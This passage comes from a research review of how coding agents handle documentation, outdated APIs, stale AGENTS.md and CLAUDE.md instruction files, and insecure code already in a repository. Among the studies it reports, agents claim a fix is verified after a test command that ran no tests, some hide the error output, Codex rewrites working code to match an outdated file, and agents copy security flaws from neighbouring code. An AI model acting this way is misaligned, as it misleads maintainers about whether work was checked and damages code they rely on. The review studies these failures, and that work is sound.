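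The agents gave identical examples different weight depending on where each example was in the project. Like the preference for medical journals on medical topics, this rests more on relevance than on reputation. A careful programmer would do the same in this case.

A written rule could override the existing code. In a test with two of the agents, all the existing files used the opposite of the style the researchers wanted. The agents produced working code in the desired style in 59 of 60 runs when the task stated the rule and its priority, in 38 of 60 when it only showed an example, and in none without guidance. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar effect from a one-sentence instruction to rank existing code above documentation and report any conflicts.

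Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026), in *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*, tested how seven models handle disagreements between code and its documentation. They planted errors in the description, the code or both for 456 Java functions, then asked the models to find conflicts and rank the materials by reliability. The models detected errors in the descriptions 67% to 94% of the time. When only the code had been changed, they detected conflicts 21 to 43 percentage points less often than when both had been. No model reliably ranked faulty code as less trustworthy.

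A plausible description may therefore make faulty code look correct. Unlike a coding agent, the models in this test could not run the code. Some also falsely reported conflicts in up to 39% of the samples without planted errors.

When sources cover different versions, a date can influence a model much as a name does. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) tested this by adding invented publication dates to passages and asking seven models to rank them by relevance. All seven moved passages with newer dates up the list. In the most affected model's rankings, the average date in the top half became more than a year newer. A coding agent with this tendency might follow the newest page even if the project uses an older version of the library.

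### An experiment that would fill the gap

Researchers could test this directly by applying Song and colleagues' address swap to programming advice. They would use library functions released after the model's cutoff date, so that its training data covers the websites but not the functions. For each function, they would write two pages with conflicting instructions and put them on a simulated web that the agent can search.

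Each page would appear under the official documentation's address in half of the runs and under a forum's address in the other half, with the order of the results also balanced. Hidden tests would show whether the agent's code works. The experiment should include several kinds of conflict:

| Conflict | Right choice | Result of always trusting the official site |
|---|---|---|
| The official page is correct and the forum post is wrong | Official page | Working code |
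| The official example has a bug and the forum post fixes it | Forum post | Broken code |
| Each page is correct for a different version | The page for the installed version | Working code only if the official page covers that version |
| Three forum posts repeat the same mistake and the official page is correct | Official page | Working code |

To measure the effect of the name, the researchers could take the share of runs in which the agent follows a page under the official address and subtract the share in which it follows the same page under the forum address. Comparing this number with the test results would show how often the shortcut leads to broken code. In the version conflicts, the researchers could change the pages' dates to see whether the agent checks the installed version or just picks the newer page.

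An experiment should let only half of the agents run code. If a source's name affects only the agents that can't run code, then testing corrects the shortcut of relying on the name. That would help only if agents test what they read, and Gao and Chen rarely saw agents test anything soon after looking it up.

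## How documentation changes the code agents write

An agent can open the right documentation page and still write the wrong code. When a library has changed since the model's cutoff, the page conflicts with what the model learned in training, and the model may follow either.

One real case is `scipy.histogram`, a function that sorted numbers into ranges and counted how many fell in each. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, removed it from its main set of functions in favour of the version in NumPy, a related library. The fix changes one word:

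- Old: `counts, edges = scipy.histogram(data, bins=10)`
- New: `counts, edges = numpy.histogram(data, bins=10)`

A model trained on years of older code may write the first line, which fails on a current version of SciPy, even with the update note in its context.

### Following an update

The histogram change is one of 270 updates that Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected for *When LLMs Lag Behind* from the release notes of Python libraries for data science and machine learning. All came out after December 2023, too late to be in the training data of the 11 models in the study. The updates cover 45 removed or discouraged functions, 128 changed functions and 97 new ones.

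For each update, a model had to write a short program that used the updated function correctly. In one condition, it received only a brief note about the change. In the other, it also received the function's full documentation, including parameters and usage notes.

The researchers measured success with two rates. The adoption rate is the share of programs that used the update at all, even incorrectly. They used another model to identify these programs, and its labels matched human labels on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000 programs. The executable rate is the share of *adopting* programs that ran without an error on the right version of the library. The overall success rate is therefore the product of the two.

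| What the model received | Adopted the update | Ran, among adopting programs | Adopted and ran, among all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note alone | 74.64% | 42.55% | About 32% |
| Note and full documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | About 62% |

The published rates are averages across models and kinds of update. Counting all 2,970 programs individually gives similar rates, about 34% without documentation and 58% with it. By either method, roughly four in ten programs were still unusable with documentation.

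Removed functions such as `scipy.histogram` were the easiest case, since the model had often already learned the replacement. Changed functions were the hardest. Even with documentation, only 58.19% of the adopting programs ran, possibly because the function keeps its name and the model still uses the old parameters. For two models, documentation lowered the executable rate on changed functions, from 42% to 14% for CodeLlama-13B and from 78% to 70% for GPT-4o mini, the strongest model overall.

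The models wrote working code more often when asked to review their own work. Ashik and colleagues told them to reason about the documentation before writing, then to check the draft, which they could not run, for the old function, missing parameters and invented arguments. The executable rate rose from 66.4% to about 73.9%, mostly because of the check afterwards. The share of all programs that both adopted the update and ran rose from about 58% to 67%.

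The remaining failures were of two kinds. In 195 programs, the model did not adopt the update. It ignored the instructions completely in 42.1% of these cases, used only the old function in 16.4%, and mixed old and new code in 12.3%. For example, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for the new function `numpy.unique_values`, but called the older `numpy.unique` and used the new function's name for a variable.

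Another 781 programs adopted the update and then failed to run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and false assumptions about what the function does or returns caused 16%. But 47.9% were unrelated to the update. Many of these were syntax errors, which a current agent would usually fix after one run.

The models also had no tools, and their knowledge stopped in 2023. Today's agents would almost certainly score higher, but they may still have difficulty with changed parameters, because an old call with a familiar name gives them less reason to check whether it is still correct.

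### Which parts of a page help

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, tested four models on 1,017 functions from Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy. Models know these libraries less well, and they appear in far fewer public programs than the most popular Python libraries. Each task was a short piece of code with one line missing. In one, the code created the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6], and the model had to supply the call that would produce [5, 7, 9].

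A keyword search supplied the five documentation pages that best matched the task. The researchers ran the same test on Pandas, a very popular library.

| Library | Tasks solved without documentation | Tasks solved with five pages | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polars | 18% | 59% | 220% |
| Ibis | 19% | 57% | 195% |
| GeoPandas | 22% | 63% | 189% |
| Ivy | 41% | 76% | 83% |
| Pandas | 56% | 80% | 42% |

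Documentation helped least with the library the models knew best, but the gain was still 24 percentage points. When the researchers supplied only the right page, the models solved 91% of the Pandas tasks, so some of the failures with five pages came from the search or from confusion between similar functions. In one Polars task, the model needed `starts_with` but chose `ends_with` from a neighbouring page.

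The researchers then removed parts of the pages. Removing the description made little difference, and removing the parameter list slightly improved the results. Removing the code example did far more damage. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 66–82% of tasks with the full pages, depending on the library, but only 22–39% without the examples. Much of this drop occurred because the search found the right page for at most a third of the tasks without the examples. When the model received the right page directly, its score fell from 79–90% to 56–84%.

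The researchers had built each task from the documentation's example, which contained the missing line, so removing the example also removed the answer. The result therefore does not prove that examples are the most useful part of a page.

A smaller test corrected for this. It used 133 Ivy functions whose documentation pages could include an example different from the one in the task, and the models received the right page directly.

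| Model | No documentation | Full page | Page without example | Example alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56% | 83% | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 79% | 83% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 41% | 69% | 80% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44% | 66% | 78% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 58% | 85% | 83% | 74% |

Four of the five models did better without the example, though one of them by only a single task. The two weakest models gained 14 and 16 tasks without it, and when they had the example, they often copied it without adapting it. The fifth model, the only one trained to reason at length, did slightly better with the example.

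In one case, a documentation page's only example used the setting `VALID`, but the task needed `SAME`, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B copied `VALID`. Given four more examples, two with each setting, it chose correctly. An agent that reads a quickstart with one example may make the same mistake. The code can then run normally while doing something the developer didn't want.

Chen and colleagues also planted errors in the pages. When they added a false prefix to a function's name in the example code, so that `add` became `func_add`, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B each solved 37% fewer tasks. With the same mistake in the surrounding text instead, the four models solved only 3% to 8% fewer. Adding an invented parameter to the text reduced the number of solved tasks by 2% to 6%. The example code often showed that the parameter was unnecessary.

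On Pandas, the false prefix in the example code reduced GPT-4o mini's performance by only 1%. The knowledge a model gained in training can make it ignore a real update, but can also protect it from a typo in the documentation. The model may be unable to tell an update from a typo using the page alone.

### Damaged tool documentation

Coding agents also read documentation for their own tools, some of which come from outside servers. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, damaged such documentation in six ways and recorded how four models filled in the parameters. They started with 600 tool-use sessions per model and treated the original calls as correct.

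The researchers distinguished several kinds of failure. A model can send a value the tool doesn't accept, such as "Australia" when the tool requires an abbreviation. It can also send a valid but incorrect value, such as "US" when the user asked about Australia, or leave out required information. The table gives the range across the four models, and one call can fail in more than one way.

| Change to the documentation | Wrong value for the task | Value breaks the tool's rules | Information left out |
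|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data types | 14.2%–49.0% | 20.5%–24.0% | 2.8%–10.5% |
| Descriptions from unrelated tools | 11.7%–27.8% | 2.0%–4.5% | 4.2%–11.2% |
| Two descriptions swapped | 6.5%–21.5% | 0.5%–3.0% | 2.7%–9.3% |
| Examples removed | 11.5%–20.5% | 1.7%–3.5% | 4.0%–6.5% |
| Descriptions of required parameters removed | 7.8%–19.0% | 0.8%–2.2% | 5.3%–22.2% |
| Descriptions reordered | 9.8%–20.7% | 0.7%–2.8% | 4.5%–10.7% |

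Reordering the descriptions doesn't change the information in them, yet up to a fifth of calls still had a wrong value. Some of these failures are probably ordinary variation between runs, so the last row is a better baseline than zero. Compared with that baseline, wrong data types clearly did the most harm, and they were the only change that caused many calls to break the tool's rules. Removing the descriptions of required parameters mainly led one model, ToolLLaMA-v2, to leave information out.

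The models invented parameter names in no more than 3.7% of calls, whatever the damage to the documentation. They mostly used the names in the documentation but gave them bad values.

Xiong and colleagues recommend checking data types automatically. This works only if the checker has a correct copy of the rules, because a checker that relies on the same faulty documentation would reject the right value. Their experiment used older models and web services such as search tools. It did not test command-line tools or programming libraries, so the ranking of defects may differ for coding agents.

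### When the agent can run the code

Agents can make up for much missing documentation by running code and reading a library's source, but this helps less when a rule exists only in text or when wrong code runs without an error.

Error messages are of limited use to a model that barely knows the language. *Documentation Retrieval Improves Planning Language Generation* (Wang and Zhang, 2025) tested open models on PDDL, a specialised language for describing planning problems, such as how to stack blocks in a given order. The models had up to three rounds to fix errors returned by a solver. Llama-4-Scout never wrote valid PDDL with error messages alone. With relevant documentation, about half of its programs on the block-stacking problems were valid and about 30% led to a correct plan.

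The right documentation was hard to find after an error because error messages often didn't match it. For Llama-4-Maverick on the same problems, a keyword search with the error message led to valid code 43% of the time. When the model first located the faulty code and searched with that instead, the rate was 96%.

Documentation also helped more with first drafts than with repairs, and more with grammar than with meaning. On the hardest set of problems, the models produced almost no correct plans with any method. The difference between drafts and repairs suggests that coding agents benefit most from reading documentation before they write code. Gao and Chen found that agents seldom turn to documents after a failure anyway.

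More recent agents depend less on documentation when they have other ways to learn. In *ADK Arena*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents running on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write programs with 51 Python frameworks for building AI agents. Each agent had five minutes to explore a framework, write the program and repair it. When the researchers varied the reference material, the share of runs that genuinely used the framework stayed between 28% and 40%. It was highest when the agents could read the raw source code, and 33% when they had no reference material.

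Huang and colleagues conclude that documentation, source code and knowledge from training can largely replace one another. The experiment's design favours that result. Some of the frameworks, such as LangChain, are well known and were probably in the models' training data. The system that checked the programs also recognised more than 70 kinds of error and returned a diagnosis with a specific fix for each, which ordinary error messages rarely do, so it supplied some of the information that documentation would have provided. The experiment tested the effect of missing documentation, and incorrect documentation could do more harm than having none.

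Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, measured how much documentation helps when the code it describes is missing. They removed one source file from each of 11 test cases and asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to write a corrected version from a bug report. When the model had only the report, its files passed an average of 8% of the tests. Adding an ordinary description of the missing file raised this to 21%. A description generated with an optimised prompt, which called for details such as exact constants, imports and error conditions, raised it to 71%.

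The benefit of a description disappeared when the agent could read the file it described. On 58 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 with the bug report alone and 29 with a short description added, a difference that could be due to chance. In a smaller test, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9 of 15 tasks without a description and 4 with a long one. Arman and Molybog suspect that a full description of a readable file makes the agent more likely to rewrite the file when a small edit would do.

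*Code-QA-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern for questions about a repository. Agents scored between 0.84 and 0.87 from the code alone, and documentation raised scores by an average of 0.071 on questions that depended on it. The documentation helped mainly by explaining design reasoning that isn't evident from the code. Agents can also succeed despite errors in their guidance. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents with outdated instruction files still fixed the bug in nearly every run, though with more work.

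Documentation matters much more when it states a rule that the code does not show. Arman and Molybog wrote a small access-control program that checked its rules in the order they arrived and applied the first match. The intended policy, stated only in the description, gave rules priorities and required a "deny" to override an "allow" at equal priority. Gemini Flash-Lite was asked to add a function that followed this policy. It failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. Two similar programs gave the same result.

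When the model repeated the access-control task with pages from OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation for coding agents, it failed all four attempts. OpenWiki's page correctly stated that the program ignored priorities, but it was useless for the task because the code did not yet do what its owner wanted. Running the program would not have revealed the owner's intended policy either.

An agent can also miss features that would have saved it work. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, gave agents 242 programming problems suited to particular libraries. Three models passed about as many tests with an established library (85.4%) as without one (86.4%). Without a library, they wrote the missing features themselves, which made their programs longer and more complex.

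GPT-5.6-Luna often did this even when it had a library. It searched the files for function names that it already expected, so it didn't use features it failed to recall. With a minimal prompt, it never opened the library in 24% of runs, and it never saw 36% of the library features that the expert solutions used. That second figure fell to 5% with a prompt that told it to read the documentation and keep its own code thin. Nothing had failed, so no error message would have prompted it to look for the features it hadn't seen. The experiment did not vary the quality of the documentation, so it shows only the effect of not reading it.

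Gaps are most serious when a library change raises no error. For example, `sum()` adds decimal numbers more accurately in newer versions of Python, so a recalculated total may look right but no longer match the one stored in a company's accounts.

In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database SQLite. For each change, they listed possible repairs built from fragments of code and ran them all against hidden tests. A check on typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. When they added one unusual input, chosen from the release note to expose the change, the check accepted 6.5% of the wrong repairs and still rejected very few correct ones.

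These percentages describe a list of possible repairs, not how often models choose each one. In a further test, models wrote whole programs. Among wrong programs by gpt-oss-20b that ran cleanly, the extra input cut the share that passed from 52% to 11%. GPT-5.6-Luna made few mistakes, but they were harder to catch, and the share of its wrong programs that passed fell only from 71% to 48%.

The release note was useful even after the code was written, because it showed which input to test. An agent that runs only the project's existing tests may never try that input. In the email example, an agent could similarly read the provider's notes on a new version, find that it handles accented characters in names differently, and send a test message to someone called Zoë.

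## Outdated instructions and insecure code inside the repository

The files in a repository shape much of what a coding agent writes, and they can mislead it even when nobody meant any harm. An instruction file may describe the project as it was months ago, and existing code may contain a security flaw that the agent copies into new code.

### Why instruction files carry so much weight

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined 22,854 popular, active repositories and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level of 6,006 of them (26.3%). Like Claude Code, Codex automatically reads its instruction file before doing any work, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. Agents also return to these files later, more often than to any other kind of document that Gao and Chen tracked. A mistake in an instruction file is therefore in the context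 of every session in that project, whereas a mistake in a web tutorial affects only the agents that find the tutorial.

Phrasing instructions as commands adds to their weight. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, by Xiaonan Xu and Wenjing Wu, gives the example "Use print() for progress messages". The line is a command, but it also records how the project reported progress when someone wrote it. If the team later switches to logging, a more structured way to record messages, the line no longer describes the project but still reads as a command.

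The harness presents an outdated line in an instruction file to the model as an order. Claude Code introduces the contents of CLAUDE.md with a notice that the model "MUST follow them exactly as written", although Anthropic's documentation describes them as context that is not enforced. The model sees the code itself only as output from a file-reading tool. Xu and Wu argue that training models to favour instructions over tool output makes them follow the outdated line instead of the current code. This training also makes instruction files attractive to attackers.

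### How a line goes out of date

Tests usually catch broken code, but an instruction file can become outdated without failing any test. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which developers had never changed 73.8% of the AI configuration files after adding them.

Well-maintained projects have the same problem. Supabase, a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web interfaces. For the next 13 days, a file in its repository still listed version 18 and included an instruction for agents to skip the newer patterns. In OpenAI's Codex repository, an AGENTS.md file contained an instruction for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed.

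Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran a tool that finds outdated names in README files, unchanged, on 612 instruction files from 356 repositories. The tool extracts names of functions, files and other code elements, then checks whether each name was in the code when developers first added the instruction file and whether it is still there. Of 18,048 names that were there at the start, 230 had disappeared. These possibly stale references were in 82 repositories (23.0%), and the median affected repository had one.

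One of the two researchers inspected 50 of the 230 references and judged 32 genuine, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear. The tool also misses names that developers added in later edits, so the true share could be higher or lower than 23.0%. Treude and Baltes present the figure as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise rate. One genuine case was an AGENTS.md file that still pointed agents to a deleted conversion script. The tool can't catch an outdated convention like the `print()` rule, because the rule doesn't name anything that has disappeared.

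### A test command that runs no tests

Treude and Baltes did not run any agents, so their count doesn't show how a stale line affects one. *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, a November 2026 study by Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, measured the effect of three real stale lines. Each line was correct when the project's maintainers wrote it, became wrong when they moved some code, and stayed in the file through every later edit.

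| Case | Project | What the stale line tells agents | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | pyflow, a tool that analyses Python programs | Run `pytest tests/ifds` | The tests moved to `tests/analysis/ifds` |
| Code location | cog, a tool that packages machine-learning models | The predictor interface is in `base_predictor.py` | The interface moved to another file |
| Procedure | aghub, a project written in Rust | Put the code for a new agent in a certain folder | The folder moved to a separate package |

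The researchers prepared 22 tasks, each with one bug for the agent to fix. They ran every task with the line stale, with it corrected and with it removed, and changed nothing else. They used Claude Code with two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and repeated each combination five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs. About half of the bug reports named the faulty function, and the rest described only the general area.

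In one pyflow task, the researchers reversed a condition in the code, which made one test fail. Sonnet made the following calls in a typical run of each version:

| Call | Stale line | Corrected line | No line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the faulty code | Searches for the faulty code | Searches for the faulty code |
| 2 | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it |
| 3 | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug |
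| 4 | Runs the documented command, which finds no tests | Runs the tests and confirms the fix | First attempt to test |
| 5 | Second attempt to test | | Confirms the fix |
| 6 | Confirms the fix | | |

The fourth call in the stale version appeared to succeed. The old folder no longer existed, so pytest, the program that runs the tests, found nothing to run and exited with an error. But the agent had sent pytest's output through `tail`, which keeps only the last few lines. The shell normally reports only whether the last command in such a chain worked, and `tail` had. The output did show that no tests had run, but an agent or harness that checked only that status would have treated the fix as verified.

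With the stale test command, the agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. In 64 of those 80 runs, the agent pointed pytest at the old folder at least once without running a single test, and Claude Code never marked such a call as failed. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix ran no tests, which never happened in the 40 runs with the corrected line. In 16 runs, Haiku made the failure even harder to see by using a command that discarded the error messages.

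The other two lines had different effects. The table shows how many runs used the outdated path.

| Case | Line left stale | Line corrected | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The stale code location had no effect in any of the 84 runs, even though the wrong line was in the context every time. The tasks used to test it involved code in the same package as the old file, but none of them required the file itself, and the agents found the right place within two calls. This suggests that a stale line matters when the task leads the agent to whatever the line describes, so wrong locations could still cause errors in other tasks.

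The procedure case supports this explanation. When the bug report described only the general area, the agents looked in the outdated folder in 39 of 40 runs. When the report named the function and its current module, Haiku looked there in only 4 of 20 runs, but Sonnet still did in 12 of 20.

The agents fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the stale lines, 240 with the corrected lines and 242 with the lines removed. On four of the pyflow tasks, Sonnet produced identical patches in all 15 runs. A maintainer could not have told from the test results or the finished code that the instruction file was wrong.

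### The cost of leaving the line in place

Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale test command and 5.8 with the corrected line. This is the only difference in effort that Mehtiyev and colleagues could detect for a whole case, and it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show an effect in either direction.

The line adds only two tool calls to a run, but it will add them to every later run that reaches it. Over 500 such runs, that would be 500 × 2 = 1,000 extra tool calls, while correcting the line takes a one-line edit. If Sonnet's other rate also held, the first check would test nothing in about 500 × 19/40 ≈ 238 of those runs. If one session in ten involves these tests, it would take 5,000 sessions to produce 500 such runs.

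The agents did little to prevent the same problem in later runs. In 130 of the 133 runs where an agent went to an outdated path, it found the current one, usually by searching the repository. Agents mentioned the mismatch in the final message to the user in only 21 runs. Sonnet mentioned it in 17 of 20 runs when the bug report named the function, because it then usually ran into the bad command while checking its own fix. It never mentioned the mismatch when it ran into the command earlier, while reproducing the bug. No agent suggested correcting the line, and none changed an instruction file in any of the 732 runs.

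The agents had only been asked to fix a bug, so leaving other files alone was reasonable. In 22 runs on aghub, Haiku reported other outdated parts of CLAUDE.md, often adding that it hadn't changed them because they were not part of the bug. But a maintainer who sees only a correct patch has no reason to look at the instruction file.

Deleting the line only partly fixed the problem. Without any test command, Sonnet again needed 7.8 calls per run because it had to work out how to run the tests. In the procedure case, agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code in 20 of 80 runs. Only correcting the line kept them away from the old paths completely.

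These results come from tests of three stale lines on small bugs, using two models from one company. They show how a stale line can affect an agent, but the rates could be quite different in other projects.

### Wrong rules about how to write code

An outdated coding rule gives an agent no sign that anything is wrong, whereas a missing folder eventually produces an error or an empty result that prompts the agent to look elsewhere. If an old rule tells the agent to print messages instead of logging them, the code runs just as well, so the mistake stays in the finished work.

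Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Each project required four or five choices, such as whether to print or log messages, or whether to store money as whole cents or decimal numbers. Each convention appeared in the instruction file about as often as in the code, so a model's bias toward one convention could not explain the results. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

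The agents followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final message in 79 of 80 runs, but still followed the file in 86.2% of the choices in those runs. In one message, it listed the existing files that used logging and said they went against CLAUDE.md, treating the working code as wrong instead of the outdated file.

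Codex mentioned the conflict between AGENTS.md and the existing code in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 of the 80, it rewrote the existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. In one project, Codex replaced a type called `Column` with plain text values because AGENTS.md specified them, so the old tests could no longer load `Column`.

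Xu and Wu reversed the pattern by adding one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code when the documentation conflicted with it, and to list every inconsistency. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices, reported conflicts in all 160 runs and never rewrote existing code. The share of runs that passed all tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

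The sentence worked this well partly because the file was always what was outdated in these projects. If a team had just decided to store money as whole cents, and had written the rule down but not yet changed the old code, the same sentence would tell agents to keep using the method the team wants to abandon. In Arman and Molybog's access-control task, too, the written policy was right and the existing code was wrong. A safer version might tell the agent to stop and ask when a conflict affects money, security or stored data, though Xu and Wu did not test this.

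The reversal is consistent with their explanation that the file takes precedence because the agent receives it as an instruction, but it does not prove that explanation. A direct test would give the agent the same outdated rule once as an instruction and once as ordinary text in a file it opens.

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had already found that agents followed a written standard over the surrounding code on every contested decision in 39 trials, even when the standard called for the worse practice. For example, the agents stored money as floating-point numbers, which hold most decimal fractions only approximately, although the existing code used whole cents. In Xu and Wu's study, however, Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money.

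Mohammadi and colleagues also compared a bad standard with having none. They ran ten trials under each of three conditions and scored 3,385 decisions in total:

| What the agent had | Decisions that used the better practice |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| The code alone | 33% |
| A standard that called for the worse practice | 0% |

A bad standard was worse than none, because it kept the agents from following the better practice they would sometimes have picked up from the code. Deleting an outdated coding rule therefore helps, unlike deleting the pyflow test command. But the agents picked up the better practice from the code alone only a third of the time, so a correct rule helped far more than deleting the outdated one, as with the test command.

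### Whether instruction files help at all

All of this assumes that a correct instruction file is worth having, which researchers dispute. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that such files raised costs without clearly improving results. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent finished sooner with one. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) found that a carefully refined file led to more solved tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no effect on success with either of two agents.

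| Study | Agents | Tasks | Result with instruction files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, with four models in all | 438 bug fixes and features | Success changed by −2% to +2.4%, none of it statistically clear; generated files raised cost by 20–23% |
| Lulla and colleagues | Codex with one model | 124 small pull requests | Median running time fell by 28.6% and median output by 16.6%; correctness not tested |
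| Shepard and Albrecht | A small open model in a simple harness | 500 bug fixes, four trials | 33.0% solved with a refined file, 28.3% with a basic one, 25.5% with none |
| Khatri | Claude Code and Codex | 17 tasks from three projects | 53–56% solved by Claude Code and 53–59% by Codex, with or without a file |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Lulla and colleagues recorded time and text, and checked by hand only that 50 of the results were serious attempts. An agent that finishes sooner may have worked more efficiently or done less. The saving also applied only to the text the model wrote. The median total, including what it read, was slightly higher with the file (226,582 tokens) than without it (223,707). Gloaguen and colleagues measured cost in dollars, which also reflects what the agent reads.

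The tasks and files also differed. Lulla and colleagues chose pull requests of at most 100 changed lines, and files that covered a project's conventions, structure and purpose. Gloaguen and colleagues also included larger tasks, and compared agent-generated files with developer-written ones.

The agents clearly followed the files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. They also ran more tests and opened more files, which helps explain the higher cost. Overviews of the repository did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. Developer-written files did better than generated ones, perhaps because developers know things that an agent can't find by reading the code.

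Shepard and Albrecht argue that whether the file helps depends on how it is produced. They started with a basic file that described the project's structure and gave general advice. A model then invented ten bug-fixing tasks, attempted them using the file, judged its own attempts and edited the file to address the failures. After three to five rounds, the file for Django, a web framework, had an instruction to name a specific test class before proposing a change, in place of the earlier advice to run the smallest relevant test. It also specified which file to trace when working on inheritance.

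The refined files helped mostly by making the agent more likely to produce a usable patch. The share of tasks with a patch that the tests could evaluate rose from 41.7% to 56.2%, while about 59% of those patches were correct with or without guidance. Many of the additional successes were simple changes in hard-to-find places.

File quality can't be the whole explanation, since even the basic file helped this agent, while similar generated files didn't help the agents Gloaguen and colleagues tested. The agent's strength may matter too. Shepard and Albrecht limited their small model to about 16,000 tokens of context, so it had more trouble navigating a large project than a leading agent would.

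Khatri offers another explanation. A file can only change the result of a task that the agent solves on some attempts and fails on others, and those tasks differ between agents. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six were borderline for exactly one of them. Two studies with different agents could therefore get different results because of the tasks they used. Khatri's study was too small to settle the question, with an estimated 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

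One of Khatri's projects shows how an AGENTS.md file can save work without changing the success rate. The file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per task without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the time per task fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The comparison covers only five tasks, but the mechanism is plausible because the agent could otherwise learn about the delay only by waiting.

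Overall, the evidence supports short files that contain facts an agent can't easily find in the code. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend much the same, and a short file also has fewer lines that can become outdated. A common reason to write such a file is to get agents to follow team conventions that the tests don't check, but none of these studies measured whether agents did so.

### Insecure code as a model for new code

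A sentence telling agents to follow the existing code solved the problem in Xu and Wu's projects, but that advice is good only if the code is worth following. In *Precedent or Intent?*, agents copied the style of the most closely related files, and they can copy security flaws in the same way.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by giving agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the existing code was. In the first experiment, three agents wrote 96 small web applications. Each new application went into a folder next to up to five finished ones, which it did not depend on. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each finished application. They ran functional tests on the new application and attacked it, for example by trying to read files outside its folder.

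When the neighbouring applications were insecure, the share of new applications that worked and withstood the attacks fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours. When the neighbours were secure, it rose by 4.4 points. The agents did not need to look at the neighbouring applications and had not been told to. Flaws in the neighbours had little effect if they were of a kind that could not occur in the new application, so the agents were copying particular patterns and not just becoming careless.

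The second experiment used real projects written in C and C++, languages in which a missing check can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of its memory. The researchers chose 20 places with a known flaw of this kind, removed the code there and asked the agent to write it again from a short description that did not mention security. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary check or lacked it. They tested the finished program with an input known to crash the flawed version.

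In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol read a neighbouring file with similar logic. The agent's code checked the size of the data when that file did, but left out the check when the researchers had removed it from the file, and the program crashed.

When similar code in the project was insecure, the share of secure results fell for all five models, by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average of 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. The effect was probably larger than in the first experiment because the agents had to read the surrounding code to complete the task. The researchers selected places with a known flaw and a close match elsewhere in the project, so the average doesn't describe ordinary programming work.

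Instructions changed the size of the gap but did not close it:

| Added instruction | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful not to copy bugs, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

Instruction files often include a line such as "follow the existing code style", and here it made the copying worse. The warning against copying bugs had a drawback in the web applications, where it also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code. The agents therefore seem to have relied less on existing code of any kind instead of picking out the flaws.

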